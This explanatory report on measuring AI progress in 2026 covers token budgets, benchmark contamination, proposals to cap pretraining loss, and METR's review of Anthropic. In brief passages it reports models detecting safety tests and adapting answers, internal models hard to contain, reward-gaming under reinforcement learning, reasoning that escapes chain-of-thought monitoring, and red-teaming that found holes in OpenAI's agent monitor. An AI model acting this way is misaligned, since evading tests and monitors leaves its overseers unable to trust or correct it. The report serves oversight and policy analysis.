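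METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra calculates that AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive to double the pace of progress, and perhaps ten times as productive to sustain that pace as easy improvements run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company with more productive researchers will also give them more compute for experiments. Counting that compute separately brings AI's share below half.

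On this evidence, catching up and a larger model still seem to best explain Mythos Preview. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. There is more evidence that AI assistance helped keep progress fast through October 2026, though outsiders can't check how much it helped.

### How tests understate capability

A cap on tokens can hide what a model can do. No model finished AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, which is 12 times AISI's earlier cap of 2.5 million. If a model's results are still improving when it runs out of tokens, its score is a lower bound on its ability.

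AISI found similar effects in other tests. In its set of narrower cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. Extra tokens let an agent spend longer on one line of work, checking and correcting it, or make several separate attempts.

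A change in the token budget can look like a break in the trend. When AISI raised its token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's 80% horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes to four hours. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, that increase would normally take a year. A tester who raised the budget just as a new model came out could therefore report a year of progress that came only from the larger budget. But keeping the old budget can hide a real jump, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI tests at several budgets and now checks whether results have stopped improving before it treats a budget as large enough.

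Improvements are also harder to detect when a test has few tasks left that a model can't do. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and its scores follow the S-shaped curve used in capability indices. An improvement that raises one model's score from 50% to 62% would raise a stronger model's score from 95% to only 97%. Chance alone typically moves a score by about 5 questions near 50% and about 2 near 95%, so the improvement is more than twice the size of the noise in the middle of the scale but no larger than the noise near the top.

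METR's tests already had this problem in late 2025, when it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. One of the main researchers behind the original time horizon study, writing for METR (2026), had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. With intervals this wide, a new model could be twice as capable as the previous one without a statistically clear difference in their results.

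Evaluators often have little time to find harder tasks. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before the model's release and called its assessment preliminary. It ran only a few tests of its own, including one of open-ended research, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. That many scores can reveal a broad jump, but they do not replace outside testing of what the model can do with more time and better tools.

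In early December 2026, OpenAI reported that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a live news page. When a model does this, a good result on a safety test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. AISI separately warned policymakers that monitoring was improving too slowly compared with the models.

The error caused by models recognising tests is hard to correct because it probably changes from one generation of models to the next. Comparisons between models would still be fairly reliable if every model recognised tests equally often. But if newer models recognise tests more often, safety scores could improve while behaviour outside the tests stays the same or gets worse.

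### How tests exaggerate progress

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40% when METR left out publicly available tasks, which equals almost three months of progress if time horizons double every 3.6 months. Contamination may not explain all of the fall, because the public tasks may be easier for models for other reasons.

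Keeping test questions private only partly solves this. Developers train heavily on tasks that a computer can grade, so a new benchmark may resemble the training tasks even if no model has seen its questions. METR concluded in a January note that evaluators who want to avoid overestimating real-world performance would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard.

Selective reporting can also distort a trend. Anthropic calculated Claude Opus 4.8's index score from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that the scores of earlier models also shifted slightly, so anyone using them had to recalculate how they relate to METR's data. There is no sign that Anthropic chose the 11 to make the new model look better. But outsiders can't easily tell how a different selection would have changed the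 result, and a company with hundreds of internal benchmarks has many to choose from.

Even a real gain on a benchmark may not carry over to other work. METR's method gives similar time horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed, although a higher price should usually mean more hours of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic.

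Trials with real workers should settle some of this, but they have become harder to run. METR found that AI tools slowed developers down in early 2025 and that newer ones speed them up (METR, 2026). In August 2025 it began a larger trial in which developers would do some tasks without AI, but many refused to take part because of that condition. METR (2026) considers the estimated speedup unreliable and probably too low, because the developers who benefit most from AI are likely the ones who stayed away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered.

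Todd prefers revenue as a check because customers are unlikely to keep paying for a model that does well only on tests. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. This is evidence of an acceleration, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose partly because Anthropic's share of the total grew.

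### False alarms and missed jumps

How much evidence an assessor should demand depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that a jump is real, F the cost of responding to a false alarm and M the cost of failing to respond to a real jump. Responding is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose missing a real jump does 20 units of harm, and let p be the probability that the jump is real. If two unnecessary weeks of testing do 1 unit of harm, the extra testing is worthwhile once p exceeds about 5%. If an unnecessary long pause does 10 units, p has to exceed 33%. The numbers are invented, but the required probability depends on the response, so one standard of proof for every response makes little sense. Greenblatt's uncertain evidence of August 2025 could have justified more testing long before Epoch AI had enough data for a formal result.

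If an assessor checks 12 releases a year and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one that year is 46%. Each false alarm takes testers' time and delays a useful product, and after several of them a company's board may start ignoring warnings. A modest first response, such as repeating the tests with a larger budget, limits these harms and provides better evidence for deciding whether to do more.

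A missed jump is often harder to correct than a false alarm. A company can release a delayed model two weeks later, but it can't recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A missed jump can also lead the company to base its next model's safeguards on a trend that no longer holds.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a milder example. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold that depended on whether AI had roughly doubled the pace of its progress. In the public report, Anthropic described the effect as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The uncertainty runs from about 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful.

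METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If they had, missing it reduced the warning time but did no direct harm. METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after that date, which is slightly longer than the time horizon now takes to double. An early-warning threshold would be more useful if it applied as soon as a factor of 2 was reasonably likely, because a company that waits for its best estimate to pass 2 will be late about half the time.

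## Pretraining loss as a measure shared between companies

A warning is most useful if it comes before a model is finished. Capability evaluations usually come later, because testers want a model that has been through reinforcement learning and can use tools. Developers can measure pretraining loss during the first stage of training and as soon as it ends. They rarely shared the results until November 2026, when OpenAI published its figures and Anthropic followed within two weeks.

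### From probabilities to perplexity

Loss is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", where p for the last token is the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words.

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, 25% and 80% at three places in a text. The values of −ln p are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is their average, 0.77, and the perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

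Small differences in loss add up over a long text. If the loss falls by 0.01, the model typically gives the correct token only 1% more probability, but the probability of a 1,000-token passage rises by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

### Why companies' figures are hard to compare

Loss is an average per token, and each company has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so two equally good models can have different losses. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, so that −ln p for the whole line is 9 for both. If the first company's tokeniser splits the line into 10 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.90. If the second company's splits it into 13, its model has a loss of 0.69.

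Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Several people at OpenAI replied, correctly, that the adjustment is easy. Testers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, which gives both models in the example the same result.

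The choice of test data is harder to adjust for. Computer code is full of repeated patterns, so a model usually predicts it better than it predicts a novel, and some code is more repetitive than other code. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. Kaplan therefore considers only the slopes of the two companies' curves comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Even the slopes are comparable only if, as models improve, both sets of code become easier to predict at a similar rate.

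A common test set would solve most of this. The text would have to be secret or newer than every model's training data, because a model can memorise text it has trained on. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect that a reasonable third party could build such a test set fairly easily. The companies would have to either let that third party run their unreleased pretrained models or trust each other to run the test honestly.

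### What OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the losses of 13 pretrained models from GPT-3.5 onwards and one unreleased model. OpenAI measured them all on the same internal code, which it had kept out of their training. Pachocki accepts that the figures help competitors but considers shared safety measures more urgent. The losses below are from 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026). The perplexities are calculated on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

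| Date | Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | 2.48 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 and 5.1 | 0.893 | 2.44 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 2.43 |
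| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex and 5.4 | 0.871 | 2.39 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 2.33 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 2.29 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 2.19 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which analysed these data by fitting a line with one bend to the 13 released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

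The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is 0.904 − 0.876 = 0.028. At the old rate of 0.022 per year, OpenAI would have needed about fifteen months to close it (0.028 / 0.022 = 1.3 years). At the new rate of 0.156 per year, it would need about two months (0.028 / 0.156 = 0.18 years).

The old rate averages two quite different periods. Loss fell by 0.073 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by only 0.025 in the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, or less than 0.01 a year. The rate in 2026 is therefore about twice that of 2022–23 and about 17 times that of the 33 months after GPT-4. "Seven times" fairly describes the fitted line, but it makes the earlier progress look steadier than it was.

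### Doubts about the bend

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement. One possible cause is that newer models train on more code. OpenAI was concentrating on programming agents, so it could plausibly have put more code in its training mix in 2026. Its models would then get better at predicting code even if they got no better at predicting anything else.

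Open-weight models provide some evidence against Ord's explanation. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of 19 of them on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all of it newer than the models. The losses on the three kinds of data correlated strongly, and using one instead of another barely changed the relationship between loss and capability. But none of the models were OpenAI's, so the result doesn't rule out the explanation.

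OpenAI also admits that it has little held-out data. This matters less for the trend than for the individual figures, because every model predicts the same text and an unusually hard passage raises the loss of all of them. A small sample of one company's code could still be unrepresentative. It may also closely resemble other company code in the training data, in which case later models could score well partly through memorization.

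A change of tokeniser may have distorted the earlier part of the curve. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4o uses a newer tokeniser than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. The newer tokeniser has about twice as many possible tokens, so it tends to split text into fewer, longer pieces, which raises the loss per token. If it produced 2% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.886 with the old tokeniser, a difference of about ten months of progress at the old rate. Part of the flat stretch would then be an artefact, and the bend would be less sharp. The fall during 2026 would still be real unless OpenAI changed the tokeniser again.

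Mowshowitz doubts that the overall shape is an artefact, and a fall from 0.888 to 0.761 in eleven months seems too large for these errors to explain. People disagree more about its cause. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the improved methods to increasingly large runs, using computing power it had previously been unable to use well. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

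Pachocki gives a similar account. In a footnote, he attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute and only part of it to automation, although he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. 日本時事新聞 cites a separate OpenAI report, according to which people came up with every idea that the pretraining staff considered important for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers credited the company's programming agent, Codex, with important insights.

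If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the fall in loss should slow as the company runs out of unused ideas. The unreleased model will be an early test. Its loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, or a little over two months of progress at the new rate, so a release in January 2027 would put it roughly on the new line. A much later release, with no other improvement in between, would suggest that the fall has slowed.

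### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki wants companies to use loss to decide when to stop. He argues that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining and that later methods mainly make use of it. Benchmarks of particular skills last only a few years, and researchers would learn almost nothing from running GPT-3 on today's tests, whereas OpenAI has used the same kind of loss measurement throughout. He also thinks lower loss has reliably preceded new abilities. Breakthroughs on open mathematics problems began to come one after another once OpenAI was internally testing a model with a loss of about 0.76.

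He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. At the new rate, the loss of OpenAI's released models would fall from 0.761 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in just over six, which means between April and June 2027. At the old rate, this would take about three to four years. A successor to the unreleased model could reach this range by February.

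Under the proposal, before developers first use a model in that window, they should agree on how to evaluate such models, how to look for flaws in the safety arguments for them, and what to disclose. They should also commit to shared limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone. Further limits and milestones would follow.

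His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice where a company reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers and looks for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's research, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, suggests that models with lower loss can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less to monitor. Perhaps the best reason to base a limit on loss in particular is that lowering it makes a model more capable but also weakens one of the main safeguards.

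The proposal does not set a value for the first limit or a penalty for crossing it, and it names no one to check the figures. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to continue past a limit. If he is right, companies would have to choose between stopping indefinitely and weakening the milestone.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. The first is that companies measure loss on different data. The second is that loss does not show what a model can do, so it is useful only to people who believe that new abilities will follow when it falls. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator could therefore know that a model's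 loss is 0.70 without knowing whether to worry about biology or computer security.

Loss also doesn't measure most of what happens after pretraining. Training a model to reason at length can make it far more capable without lowering the pretrained model's loss.

Finally, some of any text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes 13%. A limit set a fixed distance below the loss of today's models could therefore allow a modest improvement or a very large one.

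### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, but argued against relying on loss alone. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to a limit on loss mainly because it would miss reinforcement learning. He also compares loss with Anthropic's internal capability index, using figures that oaoage reproduces.

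| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss fell by 0.002, which is about one month of progress at the old rate, but the index rose by 22 points. If Anthropic's scale is close to Epoch AI's, on which the frontier has recently gained 15.5 points a year, that rise is about 17 months of progress. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

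A cap would have failed badly in that period. If the companies had agreed in mid-2024 not to go below a pretraining loss of 0.90, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Pretraining still mattered, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, but OpenAI gained more from reinforcement learning than from its much larger pretrained model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change a model's measured loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. Developers normally want a low loss, but a cap would give them a reason to want a higher one. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

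In a subtler version, a developer could multiply every probability the model outputs by 0.95 and spread the remaining 5% thinly over tokens that almost never occur. The loss would rise by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, so a model with a true loss of 0.66 would appear to have a loss of 0.71. The developer could undo the change after the test. An auditor who inspected the code should catch this, but might find it much harder to judge an unusual tokeniser, a different training objective or a choice of data that happens to raise the loss. Larsen and colleagues think some such cases would be unclear. Davidmanheim still considers the loss of a pretrained model harder to game than most of the alternatives.

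The third objection is that companies under a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects this and warns that reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). One reason to think so is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, including behaviour that only looks good to the grader. Pachocki's worry about monitoring applies to pretraining, since better pretraining lets a model do more without visible reasoning. Neither loss curve shows which of these dangers grows faster, so the two companies would need other evidence.

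Kaplan would instead track a model's overall capability together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan also mentions evaluators inside the companies and independent outside testers, and suggests that regulatory scrutiny could deter gaming.

These measures are much closer to the dangers that a limit is meant to prevent, but they are harder to take. A test of whether a model can evade monitoring is informative only if the model tries. METR's interval for how much Anthropic's progress had sped up ran from 1.5- to 2.8-fold, and that did not separate out how much of the speed-up was due to AI. A company close to a limit could easily dispute such an estimate. A loss that an outsider measures on a fixed text is harder to dispute, so it is a useful addition to Kaplan's set,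 even if it is a poor substitute.

### Unused progress behind a cap

Larsen and colleagues consider a simple version of the proposal, in which companies do not train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. Their main concern is that researchers would keep finding better methods but could not use them in frontier models. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, companies could get 2.4 times as much effective compute from the same training run after a six-month cap, and six times as much after a one-year cap. When the cap ended, or if one company broke it, capability could rise quickly to near its previous trend. Someone could also steal the methods and use them at once.

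Larsen and colleagues still think the cap would be good on balance. It would gain time, and the unused progress would make it harmful overall only if the faster growth later did more harm than the delay had done good. Companies might also lift the limit gradually, or never. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the most blatant gaming, and the companies could then amend the standard. Their support depends on having a reasonable third party judge compliance, and Pachocki's post does not name one. They would prefer other ways to slow development, but would like this one much better if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

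How much time a cap would buy depends on how fast models improve at a fixed loss. Ivanov fitted a linear model to the 19 open-weight models, released between January 2025 and July 2026:

index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

This equation accounts for 90% of the variation in Epoch AI's index. The coefficient c is the yearly rise in score when loss stays the same, which is 6.9 points. The open-weight frontier gained 13.3 points a year overall, so 52% of the progress (interval 35% to 75%) would continue without any improvement in loss. On these figures, a one-year cap would delay the open-weight frontier by about six months.

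Ivanov treats this as an upper limit on the slowdown and is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models. Companies that could not improve pretraining would presumably move people and chips to reinforcement learning, which would then advance faster. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a cap on loss would do little to prevent the outcome that worries them most.

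### Loss as an early signal

Pretraining loss has a mixed record as a warning of changes in capability. It gave no sign of the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, because o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 then had by far the lowest loss to date, but it disappointed many users, and the loss of OpenAI's next pretrained model was back up at 0.902. Anyone who raised the alarm over GPT-4.5's loss in February 2025 would have been a year early.

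The signal was much better in 2026. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex's loss was only slightly below GPT-4.5's, which was weak evidence of a change. GPT-5.5's loss was clearly lower in April, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was lower still by July. Anyone with OpenAI's figures could have been fairly confident of a change after about five months, whereas Epoch AI took at least 14 months to confirm the acceleration linked to reasoning models. But OpenAI did not publish its figures until nine months after the change, so outsiders lost most of this advantage.

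Regular disclosure could provide still earlier warning, because a company knows the loss before it starts reinforcement learning. Outsiders already know that OpenAI has a model with a loss of 0.732, although they can't run benchmarks on it. A sharp fall in loss would be a good reason to prepare harder tests and book evaluators' time before the model is ready. On its own, it would be a weak reason for a long pause, given what happened with GPT-4.5. A flat curve should not be treated as reassurance either.

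Loss also reflects improvements that a compute threshold misses. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, is unsure that loss is the right measure for slowing development but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If outsiders had both the loss and the training compute for each model, they could estimate how much of the fall in loss in 2026 came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Neither OpenAI's losses nor Anthropic's upper bound on compute is enough for that estimate.

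## Evidence from inside AI companies

OpenAI could see its pretraining loss falling faster for about nine months before it told anyone outside the company, and its staff could also use the new models. Companies test a model, add safeguards and give it to their own employees before they release it, and they never release some models. Anthropic had not yet announced Claude Mythos Preview when it polled its researchers in March 2026 about how much the model helped them. Someone who follows only public releases may therefore be studying one generation of models while company staff are already using the next to help build the one after it.

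### The gap between internal and public models

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe their company can safely release the strongest of these models. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

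The phrase "far more powerful" does not specify the size of the gap. For scale, if time horizons double every 3.6 months, an internal model three months ahead of the public one would have a time horizon 1.8 times as long, and a model six months ahead would have one 3.2 times as long.

Public models show a company's rate of progress with a delay if the gap between its best public and internal models stays constant, but they understate that rate if the gap widens. Suppose a company's best public model is two months behind its best internal one in January and five months behind in July. In those six months, the public models advance by only three months' worth of internal progress, so the company appears to have slowed to half speed. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. If public models' benchmark scores flatten in 2027, that would therefore be weak evidence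 that internal progress has slowed.

### What Anthropic measures about its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing measurements of how much of its research AI does, how people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had given detailed figures relevant to the first two.

The simplest measure of AI's share is the fraction of code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote, which was more than 80% by May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These are nearly the same finding, because if engineers had kept writing as much by hand, an eightfold total would put AI's share at seven eighths, or 88%. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it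 counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

AI's share of the work also doesn't measure what would have happened without AI. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a class of software errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Probably nobody would have done it without Claude. The fixes raise AI's share of the work, but that increase is little help in estimating how much sooner the next model will arrive. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calls such shares "relatively useless" for this reason.

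Anthropic's March poll asked 130 research staff how much they produced with AI compared with having no AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain more strictly, as one where Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if its technical staff did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

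Tests with a fixed goal are easier to interpret. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% does not mean that Mythos Preview has better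 judgement than its users. The rise between the two models is more informative.

One measure of the oversight of agents is how often staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over in the middle of a task. That rate fell steadily for a year, while Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. But people also intervene less when they stop paying attention, and Claude was again the judge of success. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

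These figures don't show whether oversight would catch an agent that was trying to avoid it. Testing that requires someone to act as such an agent, as METR and Redwood Research did for three weeks at OpenAI. They found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents until 21 July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

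Compute allocation is in principle the easiest of the three to calculate, because the company only has to divide the chip-hours used for each purpose by the total. But a share doesn't show how much total compute has grown. If safety research keeps 10% of a fleet that triples in size, the compute for everything else triples too. The categories are also debatable, since training a model to follow instructions reliably is both safety work and product development.

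Compute figures are needed to interpret the other measurements. Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt in which

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the output of a company's researchers and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If the company also doubles the researchers' compute, progress doubles. An outsider who sees progress double can't tell how much of the speedup came from AI without knowing how much compute went to research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

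### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as calling its access to internal data "unprecedented".

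According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models. It worked from Anthropic's records of their scores. METR could place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the others by using the date most employees got access to it.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval for the growth of Anthropic's capability index, because that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternative assumptions METR tried fit the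 data about equally well.

The interviews suggest how AI might speed up research. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI, so METR's own figure of 80% is best read as an informed guess.

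As METR understands it, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

METR published on 5 November 2026, a week after the work ended, which is extremely fast for an assessment of this depth. But the faster growth began in about October 2025, so METR confirmed it some 13 months after it started. That delay was hardly shorter than Epoch AI's in confirming the acceleration linked to reasoning models, mainly because METR began investigating only in August 2026. Evaluators with the same access all year could probably have raised a tentative alarm by the spring.

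### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR thinks readers now have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

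This matters more because METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have reached a different conclusion. Outsiders such as nostalgebraist and Tadepalli already dispute METR's explanation of the acceleration. Estimates of algorithmic progress would help settle the dispute, but they are among the things Anthropic removed. An expert panel can cite METR's conclusion in its next report, but it can't reanalyse the data, so the citation would add no new evidence.

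Anthropic says it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. This concern is not only commercial, because a rival that learned which methods had worked could adopt them, which would speed up AI development overall. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check.

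That argument is much stronger for methods than for overall figures. Describing a new training technique would directly help a competitor, while disclosing how much algorithmic efficiency had risen in a year would mainly show what was achievable. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was of each kind.

Outsiders later learned some of what Anthropic had left out of the public version of its August 2026 risk report. The public version put the acceleration from AI below a factor of two, but Benzinga (2026) noted that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. In the private version, Anthropic called it "plausible" that the overall effect exceeded two, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.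 Readers of the public version knew that Anthropic was less certain than before, but not how close it thought it might be to its own threshold.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited the Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

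Then the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in its recent gains. Faisal explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that AI systems now help design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents also control part of the compute used to develop Gemini.

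| Statement | What it is about | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
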